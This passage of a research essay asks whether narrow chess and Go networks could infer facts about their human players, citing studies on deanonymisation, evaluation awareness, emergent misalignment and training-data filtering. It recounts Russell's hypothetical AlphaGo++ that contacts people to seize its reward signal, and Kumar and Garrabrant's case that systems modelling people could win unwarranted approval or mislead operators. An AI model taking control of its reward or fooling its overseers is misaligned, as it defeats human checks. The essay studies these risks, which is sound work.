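If the saving were 0.1 bits a move, Karvonen's training set would be just large enough, but at 0.01 bits even the 9.15 billion moves used to train Maia-2 would fall slightly short. The saving is probably at the lower end, because the first theory already includes skill and style, which account for most of what researchers have managed to predict about individual players. Knowing a top player's identity gave Carlson a 0.4 per cent gain, which would be 0.008 bits at 2 bits a move, and that includes any gain from knowing the player's style.

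The formula also compares the theory with people to too weak a rival. Suppose all the savings come from a few patterns, such as more blunders late in long games. A third theory could list these patterns without saying what causes them. If the list takes 10,000 bits and predicts just as well as a theory of people that takes 100 million, the list is better no matter how many games there are. A theory of people is better only if there are enough moves and it takes fewer bits than a list of everything it explains. It could be that short if the games contained a great many patterns that all followed from a few facts about human minds, but no one knows whether they do.

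The best argument for the capable reasoner is that K may be smaller, because a theory need not describe people directly. Yudkowsky imagines a reasoner with unlimited computing power that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for ones containing Earths where the stars flicker in the observed order. For chess, it would look for universes in which someone produces these games. Such a theory would have to state only the laws of physics, where to look in the resulting universe, and how to convert what happens there into a list of moves, since the evolution of people would follow from the laws. If all this took 10,000 bits (again an invented figure), a saving of 0.01 bits per move would offset them after a million moves, or about 15,000 games.

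So a reasoner with unlimited computing power might well infer that people exist from a modest collection of games. But the directions for finding and reading the games could take far more than 10,000 bits, and may be longer than the laws.

### An outside cause is easier to infer than a human one

"Something outside the game is producing these moves" is a much weaker conclusion than "these are humans, and this is how they think". Ordinary chess records support the weaker claim and several steps beyond it, but the evidence soon runs out:

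| Conclusion | Evidence in the games |
|---|---|
| Something besides the rules chooses the moves | Players strongly prefer some legal moves, and often miss the best one |
| There are many players, who differ | Strength and habits vary more between players than within one player's games |
| The players share a source of knowledge | Many games begin with the same long sequences of moves |
| The players can judge a position as lost | Many games stop well before checkmate |
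| The players have bodies, languages and a fear of death | Almost none |

Each of the first four conclusions takes few bits to state and helps to predict many moves. The last would take far more bits, and it is hard to say which moves it would help to predict. Aliens who learned chess from books and made similar mistakes would leave the same records. The reasoner could judge humans more likely than such aliens only if humans were simpler to describe or arose in more of the simple universes.

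A 2023 reply to *That Alien Message* develops this kind of objection for the falling apple. Its author, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, grants that two frames of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions. But later frames quickly become less informative because they are so alike. Once twenty frames have shown a constant acceleration, the next one adds very little.

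Watching the apple fall also doesn't show why it falls. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The obvious test is whether two apples attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre, apparently because the force was not divided by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory only by building special equipment that shut out such disturbances. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its two images, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made without Newton's or Einstein's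 theory.

Defenders of the story have some good answers. titotal argues against the claim that the reasoner would think general relativity fairly likely, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would be considering it. Solomonoff induction weights a theory by how briefly a program can state it, regardless of how long the program takes to run, so general relativity is not penalized for being slow to simulate. Computer graphics are also evidence that someone made them, and a reasoner might consider which universes produce beings who draw apples.

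These answers work better for physics than for people. General relativity can be written in a few symbols once the mathematics is in place, but no one has a short equation for human psychology. The reply about computer graphics also supports only the belief that a maker exists. A knight's move in chess resembles nothing in the players' world, unlike a drawn apple, which resembles the apples its maker has seen.

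The warning about diminishing returns applies to the break-even calculation, which treats d, the saving per move, as constant. Another million games between club players would mostly repeat the same tendencies, and a theory that doesn't mention people could include many of these as statistics. The saving per move would then shrink as more games were added.

The causes of a player's mistakes are also hard to separate. System A has only recorded games, so it cannot arrange a new one to test whether a blunder came from tiredness, haste or weak play. System C plays against people, so it could set the same trap for an opponent early and late in a long session and compare the results, although its training would have to reward it for doing so.

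### Limits on a reasoner that someone could build

Solomonoff induction cannot run on any computer because it would require knowing which of the programs still running will eventually print more output, and no general procedure can determine this. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* describes an approximation, based on a search method by Leonid Levin, that reaches the exact answer only in the limit of unlimited time. Levin's method runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the available time. Finding a program of only 100 bits can therefore take around 10³⁰ times as long as running it, and a theory of 10,000 bits would be impossible to find in practice.

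A capable AI system would not have to search blindly, though. It could build on earlier theories and test new ones in parts, as physicists did. The more serious difficulty is the computation needed to test the theory that made K small. Even if the system had the correct laws of physics, it could not simulate billions of years of evolution to predict a pawn move. It would need a shortcut, such as a direct description of how people think, and that description could again be very long.

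Neth raises a different problem, which is that the length of a theory depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language with a built-in command for human players, which would make the theory with people very short, or one in which the ten zeros followed by ones are simpler than endless zeros. The usual defence is that programs in one language can be translated into another. If a translator takes c bits, switching language changes K by at most about c bits and the break-even point by at most c/d moves, so with enough data the initial difference stops mattering. Neth shows that this defence fails for the computable approximations, which do not always come to agree with each other. Any system that someone could build would use one of these approximations, so its conclusions about the players might always depend on its built-in assumptions, however many games it processed.

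General limits on prediction are another reason to doubt that a far more capable system could infer the outside world from a board game, but they are less decisive than some critics suggest. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reviews the argument that extra intelligence soon stops helping in an unpredictable world. For many kinds of forecast, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. Weather forecasts deteriorate because forecasters can observe only a small part of the atmosphere, and small initial errors grow with time. Forecasts of human societies have similar problems. Sotala replies that the existence of limits does not mean that people are near them, and concludes that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence.

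That reply is partly right. The researchers who identified players from 100 games extracted far more from the records than any human reader is likely to see. But a narrow system's main difficulty is that its data contain little about most human traits, and greater intelligence cannot supply the missing information.

Sotala's review of human expertise also suggests why skill at the game might not bring insight into its players. People become experts only where they get good feedback. He reproduces a 1992 list that puts chess masters among the professionals who perform well, and clinical psychologists and lie-detector examiners among those who perform badly. System A gets feedback on every move it predicts, but none on whether it has correctly judged a player to be tired or afraid.

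Solomonoff's reasoner gives weight to every complete theory, but a network trained by gradually adjusting its parameters has to reach a theory through small changes that mostly improve its score. A crude estimate of a player's strength improves predictions immediately, so training can find it, but a quarter of a theory of human evolution would not improve them at all. The network also needs room for the theory. A theory of 100 million bits would take up 2 bits in each of the 50 million parameters of Karvonen's larger network, which also has to store what it has learned about chess. A bigger network could easily hold the theory, but size alone would not make training find it.

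### AlphaGo and its reward signal

In a well-known argument, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that a clever enough Go program trained by self-play would discover that people exist, although self-play is the hardest case for any such inference. The argument appears in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a discussion of *wireheading*, a term that comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward system in their own brains. One rat kept pressing without stopping to eat or drink until it collapsed. Russell asks whether AlphaGo, which receives a reward of +1 for each win in training, might find a similar shortcut.

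Russell thinks AlphaGo could not infer the outside world from Go. It perceives only the simulated board, can only place stones, and knows nothing about the computer it runs on or the code that decides who has won. But he attributes this partly to its limited intelligence. He imagines an AlphaGo++, designed more like a human-level AI system, that wonders where its opponent's moves come from and what "physics" makes its own decisions possible. It works out by experiment how its computer operates and concludes that other beings must exist. It then tries out patterns of stones to see whether these beings can read them, develops a language, and persuades them to change its reward to +1 whatever happens. Russell calls it inevitable that a capable enough system built to maximise its reward signal would wirehead, meaning that it would take control of that signal.

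The first part of this story is plausible. A system that can reason about its situation might well suspect that something outside the board runs the game, because that idea takes very few bits to state. The later steps need evidence that self-play does not provide. The opponent is a near-copy of the system, so the system's own method of choosing moves already explains the replies. If the system arranges stones in a pattern, the copy only plays another move. The system cannot detect the computer's workings unless they affect the board, for example through a fault that changes the position.

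The self-play games add no savings to the break-even calculation, because the rules and the program's own method already predict them as well as any theory can. By the data-processing inequality, whatever the system learns about people must come from the rules and the designers' choices. A short program can state the rules of Go, perhaps in a few thousand bits, and by Yudkowsky's own limits a message cannot convey more than its compressed length. The system might infer something about the game's makers from those bits, but it could not learn from them a language in which to persuade anyone.

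Russell's later steps become much more credible if people watch the games and respond. An engineer who changed the board size or restarted training whenever a certain pattern appeared would give the system something to experiment on. Through repeated replies, the two could build a simple code. AlphaGo++ would also need to remember the replies from one game to the next and have a reason to use them.

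## Does knowledge beyond the task grow as systems become more capable?

Russell's AlphaGo++ discovers people because it is more capable than AlphaGo. Researchers could look for a milder form of this effect by training one kind of narrow system at many sizes and probing each network for facts about people. Karvonen's comparison of two sizes appears to be the only published study of this kind. The accuracy of its probe for player strength differed by only 2 percentage points between the two sizes.

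### Larger chess networks

Other chess studies vary the size of the network but do not measure its knowledge of chess players. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares the playing strength of networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. The larger networks did better on every measure, and the largest reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

Maia-3 comes closer, because it is trained to predict people's moves. Monroe and colleagues trained it at three sizes, and its accuracy rose from 55.4 per cent with 5 million parameters to 56.6 with 23 million and 57.1 with 79 million. Each doubling in size added about 0.55 percentage points between the first two models and 0.28 between the last two. If the gains kept shrinking at that pace, accuracy would level off a little under 58 per cent, although three models are too few to establish a trend.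 Some of the improvement presumably comes from a better understanding of chess rather than of people.

Size also matters less than design here. The smallest Maia-3 nearly matched Allie, which has 355 million parameters and scored 55.7 per cent without search. GPT-3.5, a general language model with 175 billion parameters, scored 53.7 per cent, ahead of Maia-2 and the first Maia but behind the smallest Maia-3. Unlike Maia-2 and the first Maia, GPT-3.5 received the earlier moves of each game, which could explain its lead over them without anything it had read about people.

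Increasing network size may not help System B, which learns by self-play, match human moves at all. Siu and Istead tested three Leela networks with 100, 120 and 210 million parameters, and the middle one matched human moves better than the largest. The evidence is weak because the networks may differ in more than size, but it is consistent with the view that self-play contains no information about people for a larger network to learn.

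### Identifying authors

The best measurements of how knowledge about people grows come from language models, which train on large amounts of text before anyone gives them a particular task. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes, including age, sex, location and income. Llama 2 got 51 per cent of the attributes right with 7 billion parameters and 66 per cent with 70 billion. GPT-4, the best model they tested, got 85.5 per cent. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex, for which random guessing would be right about half the time.

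The researchers decided the correct answers in this test by reading the profiles themselves, with help from search engines for the hardest ones. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers, and a model could not earn credit for noticing something the researchers had missed.

Newer models can often name the author of an anonymous text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the text of the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. The models received one review at a time, with no list of candidates and no web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time, and its Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so 49 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 38 per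 cent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22 per cent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5 per cent. Even a random guess from the full list of 3,342 reviewers would be right only about once in 3,000 tries.

The models in this ranking come from different companies and differ in training data as well as capability, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of capability. Desai and colleagues trace progress over time on an easier task, judging whether a person or an AI supplied a text's ideas and whether a person or an AI wrote its prose. GPT-4o got both judgements right for 27 per cent of texts in 2024, GPT-5.2 for 59 per cent in 2025 and Fable 5.2 for 91 per cent in 2026. But the newer models had probably also seen much more AI-written text in training, which may explain part of their improvement.

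A test on 442 Reddit comments separates a model's effort from its stored knowledge. The researchers asked each model how familiar it was with each account, then had it identify the authors of the comments at several levels of reasoning effort. More effort lets a model work longer on the same text with the same parameters. Fable 5.2's results were:

| Familiarity with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
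|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

Extra reasoning helped most when the model had slight knowledge of the author. It helped little with unfamiliar authors, about whom the model had almost nothing to recall.

A text's content can also reveal who wrote it. Opus 5.5 could name an author of 12 per cent of 34 recent papers on language processing from five keywords about the topic, 53 per cent from the title and abstract, and 76 per cent from the full text. Much of this success may come from knowing who works on which topics. Chess moves have no comparable subject matter, although a player's favourite opening is similar.

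The gain from better reading is easier to isolate in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), which compared methods on the same profiles. The researchers removed direct identifiers, then matched accounts on the forum Hacker News to profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. They set each method so that 99 per cent of the matches it offered were correct, and measured the share of true matches it found. An older method found 0.1 per cent. A search based on a language model's summaries found 4.4 per cent, and adding a step in which a model reasoned about the best candidates raised this to 45.1 per cent.

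High scores on ordinary text can also come from stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged an author's age when the writing was not typical of that age. In most collections of text, older authors write more formally, so a model can score well by judging formality alone. A probe meant to detect fatigue in chess players would have the same fault if it detected only mistakes.

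### Recognising a test

A language model may also detect that someone is testing it, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This is knowledge about the model's situation rather than its task, so it is another measure of how far a system's knowledge extends.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' awareness of being tested grows with size, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of each model, the researchers used as a probe the difference between the average activations on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested ordinary use. They applied the probes to 400 prompts from a separate dataset and scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The distance between the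 best layer's score and 0.5 rose with model size, roughly as a power law.

That trend depends on which models are included. The researchers left out the Qwen family, which did not show the expected rise, because its results looked anomalous. They linked this to reports that Qwen had been trained on test data. The largest Gemma 3 model was also an outlier. Larger networks also usually have more layers, which gives them more chances for one layer to score well by luck.

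*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes of Qwen and an earlier generation of Gemma. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test, which a model could get right half the time by guessing.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe score | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
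| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

As the models grow, Qwen's probe scores rise, fall and partly recover, while Gemma's scores fall on both measures. The highest probe score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts and found no sign of it, so the original reason for excluding Qwen looks weaker.

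Models of similar size from different families differ about as much as models of different sizes, which suggests that training or design matters at least as much as size. Neither study compares the same model before and after a particular training stage, so neither shows which part of training is responsible. Prompt format also had a large effect on the one model for which the 2025 study varied it.

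In Manek's table, the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models have the family's best probe scores but do no better than chance when asked. Jiao and colleagues found a similar gap in Maia-2, which leaves chess knowledge unused at its weaker settings. A study of how knowledge grows in narrow systems would therefore need to probe the networks as well as watch them play.

### What a language model already knows

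In an example from Staab and colleagues, a Reddit user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne. The comment reveals this only to a reader who already knows that drivers there make this unusual turn.

Suppose an author lives in one of two equally likely cities, and each city has its own word for a type of junction. A reader who knows which word belongs to which city gets one bit of information from seeing the word. A reader who has no idea which is which gets none. In general, if Y is the author's city, T the text and K the reader's background knowledge, and K alone gives no information about Y, then

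I(Y;T|K) ≥ I(Y;T)

Background knowledge can thus make the same text more informative. Staab and colleagues found signs of this. GPT-4 correctly inferred 84 per cent of the attributes that human readers had typically needed a search engine to work out, compared with 78 per cent of those one difficulty level lower, which took more reasoning but less looking up.

System A has no such background. If players in two countries favour different openings, it may learn that there are two groups of players, because that would help it to predict their moves. But nothing in the games links either group to a country or indicates that countries exist. A language model could make the connection from a single article about chess. The steep rise in author identification is therefore weak evidence of how much a larger System A would learn.

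Research on *emergent misalignment* supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The model had evidently responded to what the code implied about the intentions behind it, rather than gaining broad knowledge from a narrow task.

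Later work suggests that the model had learned about malicious characters long before it saw the code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal activations before and after the extra training. They found several features that correspond to misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the behaviour most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origins of such features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, but concluded that the effect depends on a text's form as well as its subject.

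*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the most direct test, on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, the researchers located a small set of directions in the model's activations. Removing these directions throughout the harmful training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate to as high as 45.4 per cent. The test covered only one model, but the result is hard to explain unless the persona existed before the harmful training.

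A cue can trigger behaviour in a narrow system in the same way, but only behaviour that the system learned from its games. Karvonen's networks played badly after 20 random moves, apparently because the opening resembled weak play. If engineers trained one of them further on games that people had lost on purpose, it would probably play losing moves more often. It could not draw on an idea of sabotage or malice, because its training data contained no stories about either.

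### Two curves for System A

"More capable" can mean that a system extracts more from the information it has, or that it has more information. Language models have improved in both ways at once, so it is hard to tell from their progress what effect each has alone. Engineers can test the two separately in System A by changing either the size of the network or the number of earlier moves in its input.

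In the earlier example with strong and weak players, the most that a system can gain by estimating strength depends on how many earlier moves it sees. The last column of the table below gives this limit. Suppose that a network with 5 million parameters achieves half the possible gain, and that each tenfold increase in size halves the shortfall (both assumptions are invented). The gains in bits per move are then:

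| Earlier moves in the input | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million | 5 billion | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Ten | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.117 |
| Enough to be certain | 0.074 | 0.110 | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.147 |

As a system gets better at extracting information, the entries along a row rise quickly and then flatten below a limit. Giving the system more information, which corresponds to moving down a column, raises that limit. In this example, the smallest network with ten earlier moves does better than the largest network could ever do with one. If a fact left no trace in the moves, every entry would be zero.

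Maia-3's results roughly fit this pattern. Enlarging the network brought smaller and smaller gains, and adding earlier positions helped up to seven, with no noticeable gain beyond that. However, Maia-3 receives the players' ratings, so these results leave out most of what it could gain by estimating their strength.

The curve for a subtler fact might stay at zero for much longer. Temperament was worth far less than strength in the earlier example, and a small network may use all its capacity on more valuable patterns. A probe could then find nothing at several sizes and succeed at the next. A larger network might also combine hints scattered across many games, which could make knowledge of people harder to filter out of the data. So a failed probe on small networks would not show that the curve stays flat at larger sizes, though the data would still limit how high the curve could rise.

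That limit is less secure for systems that can gather information themselves. Lermen and colleagues gave a language model web search and a written profile of each Hacker News user, without names or other direct identifiers. It correctly identified 226 of 338 people, and 90 per cent of the names it offered were right. Staab and colleagues had a GPT-4 chatbot steer conversations with simulated users to get them to reveal where they lived, their age and their sex. The simulated users were instructed not to give this away, but the chatbot still inferred 59 per cent of the attributes correctly.

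System A cannot test its opponents, but System C could if its training rewarded it for doing so. A more capable version of System C would then learn more from each reply and provoke more informative replies.

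## Can knowledge of people be kept out of training?

The training data limit how much a narrow system can learn about people, so an obvious precaution is to leave people out of the data. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an advanced AI system without human models would be easier to check and less able to manipulate anyone. They are discussing systems much more general than a Go program, but their argument explains why a trace of human psychology in a game-playing network would matter.

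### A transit system for a new city

Their main example is an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. The engineers are not certain it is safe, so they first run it on data from imaginary cities, including some very strange ones. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and measurements in their favour. The engineers must then decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

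How much their approval is worth depends on how often a bad design would win it. Suppose that 20 per cent of the system's designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90 per cent of the good ones (all the figures in this example are invented). If the system knows nothing about what engineers like, a bad design looks good only by accident, say 10 per cent of the time. The chance that an approved design is good is then

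(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

If the system has learned what engineers like, and 60 per cent of its bad designs win approval, the chance falls to 0.27, even though the engineers check just as carefully. Kumar and Garrabrant express the difference in terms of mutual information. A system that models people shares more information with the people who judge it, so their judgement is a less independent check. They compare such a system to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of learning the subject, so that a high mark mainly shows skill at passing exams.

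A system without knowledge of people could also produce worse designs, since people will ride the trains. In the example, an approved design from this system is more likely to be good than one from a system with that knowledge, as long as more than 4 per cent of the first system's designs are good. But at 4 per cent, the engineers would have to reject about 87 per cent of its designs, and few would keep using it.

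A system could more easily hide its activity, break into a secure computer or mislead its operators if it could predict what they would overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant add that programming errors are more dangerous in a system that represents human preferences. If a mistake reverses the sign of the objective, a puzzle-solving system will solve puzzles badly, while a system built to satisfy people may work against them.

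Kumar and Garrabrant accept that engineers can train a system to fool them even when it has no human model. If engineers reject every design that looks wrong and adjust the system until its designs look right, they favour versions whose faults they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than training directly on human approval, and counting bits supports that expectation. Engineers who compare 1,000 versions and keep their favourite pass on at most log₂ 1,000 bits (about 10) of information about their taste, whereas training on a million yes-or-no verdicts could pass on up to a million bits.

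### Traces in the task and in the feedback

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to keep all information about people out of training. A transit problem is inherently about people. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who chose them, especially if the puzzles were chosen to help with human problems.

Garrabrant returned to the subject in a public conversation in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. By then his main concern was whether people could oversee a system by inspecting its internal workings. He thought inspectors might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. He was much less hopeful that they could tell a system that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that models them to manipulate them. If a system isn't supposed to think about people at all, inspectors can treat any sign that it does as a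 warning.

That rule needs a test for human models. Garrabrant suggested, as a rough guide, asking whether the system has mutual information with people. An audience member replied that this test was too easy to meet, and that it should count only the mutual information that remains once physics and other background facts are known.

Leela's network predicts many human moves even though it never trained on human games. Its choice of move is therefore good evidence of what a person will do, for an observer who cannot calculate perfect chess. The standard definition of mutual information does not count this overlap, because it assumes that everything that follows from the rules is already known. Garrabrant said the right quantity might be a "logical" mutual information, which nobody has yet defined.

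Shah proposed rating systems from 0 to 10 on how much they model people. In his view, a system's rating depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. A physics system would need to know little about people even if people had trained it, while a marketing system would have to understand them wherever its feedback came from.

Garrabrant's reply led him and Shah to distinguish feedback on results from feedback on the reasoning behind them. The rules of Go decide who won, so a program that learns only from wins and losses needs no human judge. If a teacher also marked each of the program's 100 moves in a game as well or badly reasoned, the marks could carry up to 100 bits per game about how the teacher thinks. Shah agreed and said he had started the conversation with a stronger claim. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a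 physics system by ten, a figure he admitted he had made up, but would add only about 1 per cent in a marketing system.

Safety researchers want feedback on reasoning because it gives people some control over how a system thinks. A system that gets feedback only on its results has to find its own methods, which people may be unable to follow. Leaving people out of training therefore reduces the risk of manipulation but adds the risk that the system's reasoning can't be understood. Garrabrant was unsure which was worse and wanted research on both.

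Shah thought that a system without human models might well be the safer choice if it were only somewhat more capable than people. He was more afraid of it if it were far more capable, because a system with its own goals might seek more resources. It would then have a reason to study the people around it, and might learn about them quickly. Keeping knowledge of people out of training does not prevent this if the system can keep learning while in use.

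### The price in usefulness

In a written reply to the 2019 essay, Shah had already argued that avoiding human models reduces performance too much. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities, so the most useful systems will be the ones that gather the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with that much information about what people want understands people very well. Leaving the information out would make the system less useful, and Shah expected developers to accept this only if they coordinated worldwide or if one developer was far ahead of the rest.

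This is a good argument about a general assistant, which has to work out what its user means. It hardly applies to Go, where the rules define the whole goal in a few lines. Some scientific problems are similar, and Shah himself cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that AI can do useful work without modelling people.

Evan Hubinger describes a more ambitious version, called "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The system would be trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would inspect its internal workings to check that it never models anything outside those subjects. He expects such a system to be much less able to trick people than one with a detailed model of them.

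Hubinger also points out that a system that reasons only about permitted subjects could still build another system that reasons about forbidden ones. Because its safety depends on ignorance of people, the first system could not help with *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. It might even make matters worse by speeding up the technology needed for more general systems without making those systems safer.

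### Facts pieced together from hints

All these plans assume that developers can keep the unwanted knowledge out. Deleting every statement of a fact may not be enough, because the remaining data may still imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would infer such a fact.

Treutlein and colleagues chose five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, and replaced their names with codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. The statements never gave the coded city's real name or country. One distance places the city on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually rules out one of them. The researchers added errors to the distances, so the model had to combine many statements to get a reliable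 answer.

After this training, the researchers asked the model about the cities without showing it any of the statements or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time. When asked what people eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57 per cent. The model did much worse when, instead of training it on the statements, the researchers put up to 200 of them in the prompt. This suggests that it had worked out the locations during training rather than when it was asked.

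In another experiment, models were trained on individual tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models' stated probabilities of heads were often inaccurate, but they tended to be higher for the coin that landed heads more often. They were enough to identify the coin used in training for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4.

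GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on the other tasks that both models attempted. But Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for complicated hidden facts, and thought it unlikely that the models of the time could recover dangerous knowledge in this way. That judgement is now two years old, and GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is a reason not to extend it to newer models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses the result alongside two related abilities. Language models can describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it, and they absorb more from sources that their training data have shown to be reliable.

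The city experiment is weaker evidence about narrow systems than it seems, because GPT-3.5 had already learned the world's geography. A network trained from random parameters only on distances between coded places might arrange them correctly on a globe, but it could not identify any of them as Paris. The coin experiment is closer to System A, because a coin's bias affects many tosses, much as a player's strength affects many moves, and can be inferred without outside knowledge.

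Training data can also pass on a trait that their content does not imply. Cloud and others reported this in 2025 under the name *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, a language model set up to prefer owls wrote lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. A filter that looked for mentions of owls would have found nothing to remove. But the effect depended on both models having the same starting model. A narrow system that begins with fresh random parameters does not share a starting model with whatever produced its training data, so it should not pick up traits in this way. It might if its engineers made two copies of one network, trained one copy to imitate people, and then trained the other on that copy's moves.

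### Filtering out a subject

The largest tests of data exclusion come from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training documents for a list of key terms. In the strict version, they deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a small trained classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those it classed as harmless. They then trained each model from scratch, so they did not have to remove the knowledge afterwards.

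The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They also retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject better than models whose makers had suppressed the knowledge after ordinary training. Earlier suppression methods usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use facts that appeared in the prompt, so the filter had removed stored knowledge but not the ability to understand the subject.

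Deleting whole documents is imprecise, because an otherwise harmless document may contain one unwanted sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an early case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned basic French because some of them quoted a phrase or two of it.

They therefore tried filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a large set of web pages. During training, a blank replaced each marked token, and the model was not trained to predict the missing token. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to reducing the computing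 power to about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and were not noticeably worse in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as the models grew, as measured by the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. This is encouraging, since a larger network might be expected to learn more from whatever the filter missed. But the filtered models still improved at medical text as they grew, only more slowly, and the largest model was small by current standards. Mistakes by the classifier weakened the effect, though a poor classifier could still work well if they set it to remove more text and trained for longer.

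Removing more text does more damage to neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures this as the share of training computation that a filter effectively wastes for each subject. A weak and a strict filter aimed at biology both wasted about 95 per cent of the computation for biology itself. For medicine, chemistry and the environment, the weak filter wasted only 7 per cent and the strict one 67 per cent. General knowledge improved slightly under both, because other text replaced what they removed.

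Game records are much harder to filter than web pages. Medical facts occur mostly in medical passages, which a classifier can find and remove, but a player's strength and style affect nearly every move. Removing blunders would hide some of this information, but it would also mislead System A about how people play. Choosing players of equal strength would not help much either, since most of them could still be identified by their style.

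### Language models that stop at a given year

A date is a much clearer boundary than a subject, so it should be easier to enforce. Several groups have trained language models only on text written before a chosen year, partly to see whether the models can anticipate later discoveries. The experiment is meaningful only if the training text contains no later knowledge.

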